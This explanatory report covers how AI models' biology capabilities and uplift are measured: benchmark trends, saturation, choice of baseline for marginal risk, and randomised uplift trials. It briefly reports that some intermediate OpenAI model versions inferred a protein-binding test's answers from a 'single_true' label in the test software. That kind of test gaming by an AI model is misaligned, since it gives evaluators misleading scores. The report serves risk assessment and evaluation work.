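Odds also allow a rough check on whether virology progress has really slowed. If the top score rose fourfold to about 44% between November 2022 and April 2025, the odds of a correct answer slightly more than doubled each year. From o3 to Astra, they grew by about 50% a year. Some of the slowdown therefore remains when progress is measured in odds. Models could be improving at virology more slowly, or the questions they still get wrong could include some that are faulty or exceptionally hard.

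To fit the formula, researchers start with a table of right and wrong answers, with a row for each model and a column for each question. A computer then searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make those answers most probable. The resulting scale has no natural zero, so only differences along it are meaningful. Researchers can use it to compare models that answered different sets of questions, as long as enough of the questions overlap.

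The fitted values can also be used to calculate how much each question helps measure a given model. Statisticians call this the question's information, and it equals a²P(1 − P). With a = 1, the information is 0.25 when the model has a 50% chance of success, 0.11 at 88% and 0.01 at 99%. A question that the model almost always gets right therefore provides about a twenty-fifth as much information as one it gets right half the time.

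*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) bases a testing method on this principle, since a question too hard for a weak model may be right for a strong one. Ramprasath, at Stanford University, fitted three related statistical models to six sets of AI test results and found that as few as 5% of the questions could closely reproduce the full ranking. A developer could use a shortened test to check each new version with fewer questions. However, even a correct ranking doesn't show how fast models are improving, because it leaves out how far apart they are.

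SecureBio's dashboard includes a Bio Capabilities Index, which uses the same method as Epoch AI's measure of general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method fits an S-shaped curve of this kind to whole tests instead of single questions, giving each test its own difficulty and slope. This puts easy tests from 2023 and hard ones from 2026 on the same scale, and lets the trend continue after testers retire an old test. However, a single index combines abilities that can change in different directions. Astra improved on virology but got worse on World Class Bio, so an access rule about virology help should depend on the virology score, not the index.

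### Saturation

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them, which can happen well below 100%. Justen found that scores on PubMedQA and on the biology questions in MMLU and WMDP levelled off well short of full marks, and suspected errors in the tests as well as saturation. If 8% of a test's official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 92%, and a further rise might only mean that it had learned the errors.

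Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, note that tests often contain thousands of barely checked questions. They propose looking for bad ones in the pattern of models' answers. Models that do well on other questions should also tend to do well on a sound question. The proposed measure captures how strongly success on one question is associated with success on another, and whether the association is positive. A question that strong models miss and weak models get right may have a wrong official answer or ambiguous wording. This pattern is only grounds for suspicion, so a biologist still has to read the question.

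OpenAI now faces this problem with its own tests. It uses four to judge whether a model could meaningfully help novices, and is considering retiring two of them because they may be saturated. One is the 60-question test of tacit knowledge. The other is TroubleshootingBench, which has 156 questions about errors in unpublished laboratory procedures. Astra scored 48.4% on TroubleshootingBench, or 63.5% with refusals counted as correct, so a developer can lose confidence in a test even when scores seem well below the maximum.

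Changing a test's format can restore some room to measure improvement. On the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA, o3 had almost matched the experts. OpenAI rewrote 108 of the questions to require short written answers, and Astra, a much newer model, scored 41.4%, below the 54% scored by an expert at the 80th percentile of the 19 scientists who took the test. Of the four tests, this was the only one on which Astra stayed below OpenAI's warning level.

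The RAND study by Ellison and colleagues, published in August 2026, addresses saturation across many tests at once. It aims to identify from test data what AI can do now that it could not do before. An average score is a poor measure of this. Suppose models already pass 80 of 100 tasks 98% of the time, and a new generation raises the success rate on the other 20 from 20% to 60%. The overall average rises only from 82% to 90%, although the success rate on the tasks that can still show a difference has tripled.

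Ellison and colleagues therefore used item response theory to identify which tasks still distinguish between models, and a taxonomy to interpret the tasks.

Recent gains were partly bound to be concentrated in difficult tasks, because models that have mastered the easy tasks can improve only on the hard ones. This is worrying because the hard tasks overlap with those that experts link to risk, so the remaining improvement may be happening on the tasks that matter most.

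### Biology and general progress

Over several years, models' performance on biology tasks has risen with their general ability. The models in Justen's series were general-purpose, and their scores rose on very different kinds of biology tests. From one release to the next, however, biology performance tracks general ability much less closely.

Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at computer security, but not at biology. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting security flaws, compared with 34 for the older model. On a test of working out how software operates without its source code, the success rate over four attempts rose from 68.7% to 99.2%. In biology, the virology score rose by about four points, the pathogen score fell by less than one, and the World Class Bio score fell by six. A developer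 that used Astra's progress in computer security to estimate its progress in biology would have greatly overestimated it.

Performance on biology tasks done with software improved more. Astra gained 14 points on ReproBAIT, which consists largely of reading a paper and writing code. SecureBio found that Astra was the first model to produce usable protein designs within the time and computing limits of another test. This suggests that general progress in AI agents carries over to computational biology faster than to biological knowledge. One exception is SecureBio's test of getting past DNA order screening, where the score barely changed, from 0.726 to 0.728.

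Models have also been slow to improve at predicting how biological systems behave. OpenAI recently assembled four tests that require a model to predict laboratory measurements, three of them new and based on unpublished data. Astra scored below OpenAI's warning level on all four. On predicting how well variants of a virus used in gene therapy assemble, it scored 0.528, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.529. On predicting how small changes affect a human protein, the score rose from 0.30 to 0.40, against a warning level of 0.60. OpenAI describes these warning levels as preliminary, so how little the scores have changed is better evidence of slow progress than how far they remain below the warning levels.

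Specialised biology software improves at its own pace. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) describes "steady, incremental progress" in such tools during the spring. Writing about the same period, Nikki Teran of NTI reports that the general-purpose models released in April made meaningful gains on biology tests, and that AI companies were launching products for life scientists. An agent that can operate specialised software benefits from both kinds of progress, so tracking only one would miss part of its improvement.

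### What could break an extrapolation

Over one year, the choice of curve affects a forecast less than whether the next models resemble the last ones. If the pace from o3 to Astra continued, a straight line would put the best virology score at about 68% in September 2027, and an S-shaped curve would put it at about 67%. By September 2029, the two forecasts would differ by six points, at 88% and 82%. Both would be too high if many of the questions turned out to be faulty.

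Future models' scores may not follow the past trend. A new training method can shift the trend, as extended reasoning seems to have done around the time of o1 and o3. A developer might also remove hazardous biology from the training data or train a model to refuse more, which would lower its score without any change in the pace of AI research. Published scores would also leave out a more capable model that a developer was keeping for internal use.

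Tests can also have flaws that are harder to notice. In one OpenAI test, only one protein in a group of five would bind to its target, and models had to identify it without being told that there was only one. OpenAI reviewed the records and found that some intermediate versions of its models had inferred this from a label in the test software containing "single_true". GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6% on this test and Astra scored 0.0%, but the difference is not good evidence that ability declined. OpenAI is retiring the test.

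A trend in one question format may not carry over to another. *Five things (July 2, 2026)* (2026), a digest of science news, describes a RAND study of seven AI agents. Many of them chose the right biology tool about 80% of the time when the question stated what the tool had to do. All of them did worse when the same question was part of a realistic task. Rising scores on plain questions could therefore overstate how quickly models are becoming useful. Plain questions could also understate progress if agents learned to handle the surrounding work while their scores on those questions stayed flat.

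The most basic limit is that experts can't grade models that know more than they do. Some tests are already close to this point. Experts score under 15% on World Class Bio, while the leading models score above 60%.

Seth Donoughe wrote *When AI outgrows our best scientists* as he stepped down as head of SecureBio's AI group. In it, he proposes having models predict the results of unpublished experiments and checking their predictions against the actual results. OpenAI's new prediction tests follow the same idea. This method should keep working however able the models become, but it makes trends harder to estimate because each new set of experiments has its own difficulty. Testers will have to run some older models on every new set to know whether a change in scores comes from the models or from the questions. Donoughe also concedes that prediction tests can't assess a new idea or research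 direction, whose value may take years to become clear, so there is still no quick way to measure how fast models improve at that kind of work.

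## Choosing the reference source to compare a model with

A model can improve quickly and still give people nothing new if they could already get equally good help elsewhere. Many proposed access rules therefore let a model answer whenever its help is "no worse than what is already available", meaning no more useful to an attacker. That phrase is undefined until someone specifies which source the model is compared with, who is using that source and the date.

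Two early studies show how much the choice of reference source matters. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 exercise in which researchers had students with no scientific training use chatbots to gather information relevant to a biological attack. The researchers concluded that the models would make dangerous agents widely accessible, but they did not check what the students could have found online. RAND researchers later ran a similar exercise with 45 people and included an internet-only group. The people who also had a model did not score significantly higher. Both findings can be right, since a model can be informative but no more so than the internet.

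### Six possible comparisons

A search engine gives almost everyone free access to public web pages, but users have to judge which pages are right and how they fit together. If a developer chooses this source, the model may give people only the information they would have found through an ordinary search. This rule is strict, because leading models do much more than a plain search. It is also getting harder to apply, because search engines now often show an AI-written answer above the links, and testers who want a comparison without AI have to switch that feature off.

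A textbook presents settled knowledge in a sensible order, explained for learners and checked by editors. Any student with a library card can use one, but it may be years out of date and can't respond to the reader's specific problem. The matching rule lets a model teach what a university course would teach, but the rule becomes less strict as models improve.

The research literature is newer and far more detailed, but it is scattered over thousands of papers that assume years of training, and many are behind paywalls. A specialist at a university can use most of it, while a beginner can use very little. A rule that lets a model repeat anything published is therefore permissive, because it treats a detail in a specialist journal as equally available to both.

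Some companies' policies treat these sources as a single point of comparison. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) quotes Amazon's framework, under which the test is whether a model gives uplift beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". Publicly available research and an internet search can give the same person very different amounts of help, so a model could give uplift beyond one but not the other.

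A human expert can ask clarifying questions, notice what the other person has misunderstood and pass on tacit knowledge, but few people have access to one. An expert can also refuse to help, ask why someone wants to know, or report a worrying request. A rule that allows a model to be as helpful as an expert is therefore very permissive if the imagined expert helps everybody, and much less so if the expert behaves as most real ones would.

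*Position* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) argues that comparisons between people and AI mean little unless testers measure human performance more rigorously and report how they did it. For example, the experts who scored 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test had access to a search engine. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) argues that waiting until models reach expert level is too late, especially for open-weight models, and suggests a threshold halfway to that level. On the virology test that would be about 11%, which leading models had passed by 2024.

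An earlier AI model is the easiest source to compare with, because testers can give both models the same questions. The resulting rule is that a new model may do whatever the old one did. This assumes that the old permissions were right and that the old model is still available. Raman and colleagues point out that a developer can withdraw a closed model quickly, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. Safeguards also matter, because if the old model could answer a question but refused to, its users never had that help.

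Anyone with suitable hardware, or an account at a company that hosts the model, can use the best open-weight model. A developer that chooses this reference source would lift the restriction on a task once an open-weight model did that task as well as its own model, which may happen much sooner for some tasks than for others.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes a comparison in the opposite direction, judging new open-weight models against the best closed ones. Models that surpass the closed frontier would get the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring. This rule has a gap if the best closed model gives certain biological help only to verified researchers. An open-weight model that merely equalled it would not exceed the frontier, yet it would offer that help to the general public for the first time. The comparison should therefore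 be with what the public can get from the closed model, not with everything that model can do. The framework acknowledges a separate limit, that a comparison on release day can't show how much harm will follow once people have modified the model.

### The literature is already partly restricted

A rule based on published research can also be affected by disputes over what should be published. Twice in the early 2010s, scientists and officials disagreed about whether particular findings should be published at all.

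The better-known dispute was over H5N1 bird flu. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in the United States submitted papers, to *Science* and *Nature* respectively, on whether the virus could become able to spread between mammals. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the work. Researchers with a legitimate need would get the details separately.

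In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to pause this kind of work. In February participants at a meeting called by the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, partly because nobody could quickly set up a workable way to share the missing details with the right people. In March the American panel reviewed revised versions and backed full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government also made Fouchier obtain an export licence. Both papers were out by the end of June.

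A model following the rule "repeat anything in the literature" would have had to withhold those details in January 2012 but could have given them in July, although the findings were just as dangerous. In between, a panel changed its judgement after reviewing revised papers, though a third of its members still disagreed about one of them.

The second case concerned botulinum toxin, which causes a rare and serious form of paralysis. In October 2013 scientists at California's public health department reported in *The Journal of Infectious Diseases* what they believed was a new type of the toxin, found in a sick baby. Researchers normally deposit genetic sequences in a public database when they publish, but these scientists held the sequence back because they thought no existing antitoxin worked against the new type. The sequence later became public, and tests at the US Centers for Disease Control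 and Prevention showed that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin.

The botulinum restriction depended on one stated reason, the lack of a treatment, and other scientists could test whether that reason held. This gave it an advantage over the H5N1 restriction, because nobody could run a similar test on the claim that the flu papers were too dangerous to print.

Both cases make the literature an awkward reference source for a model. Authors and editors have removed some material from it, and a capable model may be able to infer part of that material from what remains. A rule based on the literature would have to cover what a model infers as well as what it repeats.

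### The case for restricting only what a model adds

Those who favour lighter restrictions can argue from marginal risk, which doesn't depend on any one of these sources. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) define it as the additional risk that society faces because of a model, compared with existing technology, closed models or another stated reference point. They were writing about open-weight models, but the idea applies to any decision about access. They argue that a model that repeats biological information also found on Wikipedia only duplicates an existing risk. By this reasoning, access rules should restrict only what the model adds.

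Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for finding out what a model adds:

1. Name the threat, including who the attacker is and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without the model.
3. Describe the defences that exist without the model.
4. Look for evidence that the model makes things worse.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

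Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. The biosecurity study left out four steps, including the existing risk and the evidence that open models add to it. The researchers say an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't show by itself that the models have increased the risk.

The argument does not always favour openness. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for finding flaws in software, where attackers already had automated tools, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but the new models let people with no editing skill produce them. So the existence of an older tool doesn't show that a model's marginal risk is low if only skilled people could use that tool.

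Peppin and colleagues applied the same reasoning to biology. They found three studies that compared people using a model with people using the internet, and none showed a clear, statistically significant increase in risk. They added that information is usually needed only at an early stage, and cited estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and access to materials that the later stages require. They concluded that the popular concerns lacked scientific support and that harm from AI in biology was "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", but said it would be irresponsible to dismiss the possibility.

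The evidence behind that conclusion is dated. The models named in the three studies were GPT-4 and Claude 3, and in 2025 Anthropic reported that people using its newer models wrote plans that scored much higher than those of a group with only the internet. Several of the people who made the marginal-risk argument also worked for companies that release open models, including Meta, Mistral and Cohere. But the argument doesn't depend on the old results. Developers can still use it to decide what to measure, and a newer model may well add a great deal.

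The rule "restrict only what the model adds" goes further than Kapoor and colleagues do. They don't claim that marginal risk is enough to decide a release. Their method doesn't weigh benefits against risks and can't cover threats that nobody has thought of.

### Information that exists and information a person can use

In January 2024 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a body set up by the US Congress, concluded that language models did not significantly increase the risk of a bioweapon. Its reason, as Peppin and colleagues quote it, was that the models "do not provide new information" beyond what is on the internet. Even if that was true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because people also have to find information, understand it, combine it with other information and apply it, and a model could help with those steps.

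A hospital technician might find that a routine blood test keeps giving false alarms. The explanation may already be public, but spread across a manufacturer's notice, a paper about a different machine and an old forum post. The technician has to guess the right search term to find the paper and know some statistics to understand it. Someone then has to recognize that all three sources describe the same fault, and fix it on the hospital's machine.

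Suppose the technician has a 60% chance of getting through each of the four stages, and the stages are independent. The chance of fixing the fault is about 13% (0.6^4). Suppose a model then raises the chances of finding and combining the information to 95% each and changes nothing else. The technician's chance of success rises to about 32% (0.95² × 0.6²), two and a half times as high, even though the model supplied only facts that were already public.

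Jasper Götting raised this objection about searching, and a 2025 Anthropic article extends it. The article describes an internet full of contradictory and misleading information, and notes that a website can't help in real time when someone gets stuck. A model can sort through the conflicting pages and answer follow-up questions.

The same arithmetic also supports the sceptics in another way. If the person has only a 2% chance at the practical stage, even perfect help with the other three can't raise the overall chance above 2%. That would still be more than four times the chance without help, which is about 0.4% if each of the first three stages has a 60% chance. People who worry about models tend to focus on the multiple, and sceptics on the small final number. Both are correct, and which matters more depends on how many people might try and how much harm one success would do.

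A useful comparison specifies a person's training, source and available time, and tests whether that person could achieve the same result without the model. Time matters because a determined graduate student may be able to assemble from journals in a year what a model provides in an afternoon. A rule based only on whether the student could do it would treat the two cases as the same.

### Using a rival's model as the reference source

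Several AI companies have written a version of the marginal-risk argument into their policies, with other companies' models as the reference source. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks did so in October 2025, some more explicitly than others. OpenAI's framework allowed it to relax safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to confirm this rigorously, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic reasoned that if a rival had already passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, relaxing its own would add little risk.

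There is some sense in this. Safeguards cost money and annoy customers, and a company has little reason to pay for ones that protect nobody. But "a model like this is already available" does not mean that attackers are using it. Williams and colleagues list three things that would have to be true before relaxing safeguards left the risk of misuse unchanged:

- Attackers know that the rival's model can help them.
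- They can switch to it easily.
- They gain nothing from using two models together.

They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely, because models have different strengths. An attacker may use the best-known model, so safeguards on that model are valuable even when a lesser-known one has none.

A company would also have to measure its rival's model and safeguards correctly, usually without inside information. Its mistakes are unlikely to cancel out, because a company under commercial pressure has an incentive to overestimate the rival model's capabilities and underestimate its safeguards, and both errors favour relaxing the company's own rules.

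Meta's 2025 framework has a more basic problem. It counted a model as critical only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if either of two models could enable the attack, neither is critical and neither has to be restricted, because the attack could happen without it. Courts have faced the same problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who falls ill after working in several asbestos mines, any two of which would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine's owner could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all the owners liable.

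### How the reference source drifts

A less visible problem arises when the reference source includes earlier AI models, because each new release then becomes part of the comparison for the next. Suppose a developer makes five releases, each 10% better than the last at helping people with some biological task.

| Release | Score (start = 100) | Gain on the previous release | Gain on the start |
|---|---|---|---|
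| 1 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 121 | 10% | 21% |
| 3 | 133 | 10% | 33% |
| 4 | 146 | 10% | 46% |
| 5 | 161 | 10% | 61% |

If each model scores 10% higher than the one before, a developer that reviews its restrictions only when a model beats its predecessor by more than 15% will never review them, even though the fifth release scores 61% higher than the starting model and the eighth more than twice as high. If the developer instead compared each release with the starting model, it would review its restrictions at the second release, which scores 21% higher.

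Imprecise tests make this worse. If a test can't reliably detect a difference of less than 12%, the developer can truthfully report after every release that it found no significant difference from the previous model. Raman and colleagues give a 10% increase as an example of one that testers might detect but not call significant. They want developers to treat small gains as a reason for further testing, and warn that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in risk. They call this practice a "slippery slope" for open-weight models in particular, because each one stays available permanently.

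The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, also recognises this problem. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls it "risk creep" and adds that one irresponsible company can move the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model. Other industries sometimes require a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones, as European transport regulation does. That works reasonably well for trains because a new train usually replaces an old one, but a new AI model is often used alongside older ones, so the risks can add up.

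The obvious remedy is to fix the reference source at a date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the riskiest models already available. It finds that developers are inconsistent about which one they use. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it assessed a model's risk before safeguards, while Microsoft included current open-weight models in its baseline. The two companies could test the same model, get the same score and reach different conclusions about how much risk it added.

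*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) shows how a developer might estimate a no-AI baseline. It breaks a scenario into quantities and uses historical rates, past incidents and expert review to estimate each one for a world without language models. The developer can then estimate how much a model changes each quantity. There is little historical data on catastrophes that have rarely or never happened, so much of a biological baseline would still be expert judgement.

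Fixed baselines also have problems. The Forum objects that fixed baselines put careful companies at a disadvantage, and that the world's dangers change for reasons unrelated to AI. They also become harder to reproduce, because testers in 2026 can't easily give volunteers the internet as it was in 2023. Most importantly, a rule based only on a fixed baseline would eventually restrict help that anyone can get from an open-weight model, which is the kind of pointless restriction the marginal-risk argument is meant to prevent.

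A developer therefore needs both comparisons. Suppose the fifth release in the table is 61% better than the technology of 2023 but only 10% better than a freely available open-weight model. The 61% measures how much AI as a whole has changed what people can do, and the 10% is roughly the most that restricting this one model could take away from someone willing and able to switch. If the total change is unacceptable but the difference between models is small, one company can't solve the problem by tightening its own rules. Solving it would take defences outside the model, or limits that apply to every developer.

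## Measuring what a model adds for its users

Whichever reference source a developer chooses, the most direct way to find out what a model adds to it is to have people attempt the same task with and without the model. Researchers call this an uplift trial. A co-author of the largest public laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI systems' abilities, asked whether a novice could "actually use AI to perform wet-lab tasks they could not otherwise perform". (A wet lab is one where people handle liquids, cells and other physical material.)

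### How an uplift trial is built

That trial is the Active Site study, which found no significant uplift for novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it in full, and the trial's design is a good guide to what any such trial needs.

A trial's result applies only to people like its participants, so researchers have to describe the participants precisely. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 adults in the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four-fifths were undergraduates and half studied a biological subject, so the "novices" in this trial were mostly science students rather than complete outsiders.

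Researchers then assign people to groups at random. If participants chose their own group, the most motivated might all pick the model, and the effect of their motivation would be mistaken for uplift. An independent statistician assigned the groups using a public source of random numbers, so outsiders could check that nobody had tampered with the assignment. The group with models had 77 people, and the control group, which had only the internet, had 76.

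The control group's tools are the trial's reference source. This group could use search engines, online textbooks, papers and videos, and could read discussion forums but not post on them. Firewalls blocked its access to every known AI tool, including AI-written search summaries. The other group had the same websites plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off.

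The task should resemble the work people are worried about without being dangerous itself. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five laboratory tasks with low-risk materials. Three of these, the "core sequence", together modelled the work of making a virus. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and no teaching apart from safety training. They had to find a method and pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones.

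In blind grading, the people who judge the results don't know which group produced them. Two couriers collected samples under code names and mixed the groups' samples together before passing them on. The participants knew whether they had a chatbot, which may have affected their effort or confidence. Drug trials use a placebo to avoid this problem, but chatbot studies have no equivalent.

Finally, researchers name the main outcome in advance so that they can't measure twenty things and report the one that came out best. Before their trial started, Hong and colleagues registered theirs as the share of each group that completed all three core tasks. They changed some pass marks later. On the second day they relaxed the standard for moving on from the warm-up task, and after the trial they cut the yield required in one core task to a fifth, because participants had received too little material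 to reach the original amount. They made the second change before they knew who was in which group, so they couldn't have used it to favour either group.

They also included all 153 people in the main result, counting the 25 who left early or missed too many sessions as failures. If people without a model had given up more often, leaving out the dropouts would have hidden a real benefit of the model.

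The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design.

### Nine successes among 153 people

Four of the 77 participants in the group with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 in the control group (6.6%). One more success in the group with models would have made the two rates almost equal.

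Hong and colleagues report a P value of 0.759, which is the probability of the model group doing at least this well if models made no difference. In that case, each of the nine successful people was about equally likely to be in either group, so the P value should be close to the chance of getting at least four heads in nine coin tosses, which is about 75%. For the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level, at least eight of the nine would have had to be in the model group.

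The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent both with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters and with models more than doubling it, so "no significant difference" in this trial means that the researchers couldn't tell whether models helped or hurt.

Individual tasks are more informative because more people completed them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the percentages, and the number of people can be calculated from them.

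| Task | With models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) | Ratio of rates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) | 1.05 | 4 points |
| Cell culture (core) | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) | 1.25 | 14 points |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) | 0.85 | −3 points |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) | 1.54 | 6 points |
| Measuring RNA | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) | 1.58 | 4 points |
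| All three core tasks | 4 (5%) | 5 (7%) | 0.79 | −1 point |

The model group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the cell culture rates were 80% in the model group and 63% in the other group, a significant difference (P = 0.025). This result deserves some caution because Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests. Four independent tests of a useless model would give at least one "significant" result about 19% of the time (1 − 0.95^4).

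After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. The model treats the tasks as related and gives each participant a skill level, so results on easy tasks inform the estimates for hard ones. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any benefit. For the core sequence, the model gives a ratio of 1.32, compared with the observed 0.79.

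These estimates make better use of the data than the headline result does, but the researchers chose the analysis after the study. The estimates also depend on the next task resembling these five. The most reasonable reading is that models from mid-2025 probably helped novices a little, and that a very large effect on tasks like these is unlikely.

The researchers also split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. At 21 of them, a larger share of the model group than of the other group reached the step. These 21 results are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four. If a few more people in one group start a task, that group can be ahead at every later step.

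### Statistical power

The trial was too small for the question, although it was the largest of its kind. Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. For an outcome that people either achieve or don't, the number needed in each group is roughly

n = 8.57 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the success rate without the model and p₁ is the rate with it. The constant 8.57 corresponds to 90% power and a 5% significance level in a one-sided test for improvement, as Hong and colleagues planned.

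Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the group with models to complete the core sequence. For those rates, the formula gives 72 people per group, close to the 75 they aimed for. But only 6.6% of the control group succeeded. If a model doubled those odds of success, 12.3% of its users would succeed, and the formula gives about 440 people per group. With the numbers they had, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

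Subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) also misjudged the difficulty. In a companion survey, they expected success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them, overestimating both how many people would succeed and how much the models would help.

Easier tasks would raise success rates and therefore statistical power, but they would be less informative about the hard work that matters. A graded score is a better solution because it also records how far people got when they failed. The 22 steps were an attempt at this. For a future trial, researchers could define such a score in advance and make it the main outcome.

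### Ratios, odds and percentage points

The same result can look large or small depending on how researchers express it. Absolute uplift, the usual meaning of "uplift", is the difference between scores with and without the model. Relative uplift is the success rate with the model divided by the rate without it. Many papers use a third measure, the odds ratio, which is the odds of success with the model divided by the odds without it. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing.

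| Success without the model | Success with the model | Absolute uplift | Relative uplift | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 3 points | 4.0 times | 4.1 |
| 20% | 50% | 30 points | 2.5 times | 4.0 |
| 60% | 86% | 26 points | 1.4 times | 4.1 |

The odds ratio is about 4 in every row, but if 1,000 people try the task, the model adds 30 successes in the first row and 300 in the second. A reader who sees only the odds ratio can't tell these cases apart.

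A finding from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests leading models, shows how this causes trouble. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes non-experts who wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with a model as for those with only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that models make a feasible protocol "almost five times more likely".

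That wording is accurate only if hardly anyone succeeded without a model. If 10% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, an odds ratio of 4.7 would put the model group at 34%, or 3.4 times as many. If 50% had succeeded, the model group would be at 82%, only 1.6 times as many. UK AISI's account omits both success rates, so readers can't tell which case is closer. But the lower end of the odds ratio's interval is well above 1, so the models clearly helped people write feasible protocols.

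Writing a protocol is also different from carrying one out. UK AISI scored AI-written protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five meant something essential was missing. It then confirmed in a laboratory that selected protocols would work. The laboratory results support the scale, but they don't show that the non-experts could have carried out the protocols themselves.

In UK AISI's troubleshooting tests, the best models scored almost 90% higher than human experts at advising people whose experiments had gone wrong. That is a relative difference. The experts scored 44% in biology, so the models must have scored about 83%, a gap of nearly 40 points. On questions that included photographs, models first passed the experts in mid-2025. Test scores like these don't show how much a beginner gains from the advice.

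UK AISI says that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed, but it gives no figures. The link between use and success may not show that the model helped, because persistent people probably ask more questions and would probably do better anyway. In cell culture, Hong and colleagues found no significant link between how much people used the models and whether they succeeded.

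### The computer-based trial

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports a much larger effect. ("In silico" means on a computer.) The trial had 57 participants in two groups, who worked on eight sets of biology tasks. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with models and working with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific training and could program. Most of them did a single coding task, either with or without models.

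Its summary states that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so novices with models were right about three and a half times as often, a gain of 12 or 13 percentage points.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, while experts scored 22%. Novices with models also beat the expert baseline on two of the three other tests that had one. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison is fair only if the novices had a similar limit.

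The models often did better still on their own. On SecureBio's molecular biology test, novices with models scored 25.3% and a model alone scored 49.2%. On LAB-Bench, the figures were 42.2% and 60.5%. Many participants checked the models' answers or compared several models, and about half were unsure which answer to trust when the models disagreed. A novice who can't recognise a right answer will sometimes replace it with a wrong one. The one clear exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, on which novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%.

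Models gave no measurable advantage on one long virology task. Participants with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, which is too close to show a real difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave everyone the key research paper. Models are good at finding the right source, so giving it to the control group removed much of what models could add. Part of the task's instructions was also missing by accident, which makes the result harder to interpret.

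### Why the two trials disagree

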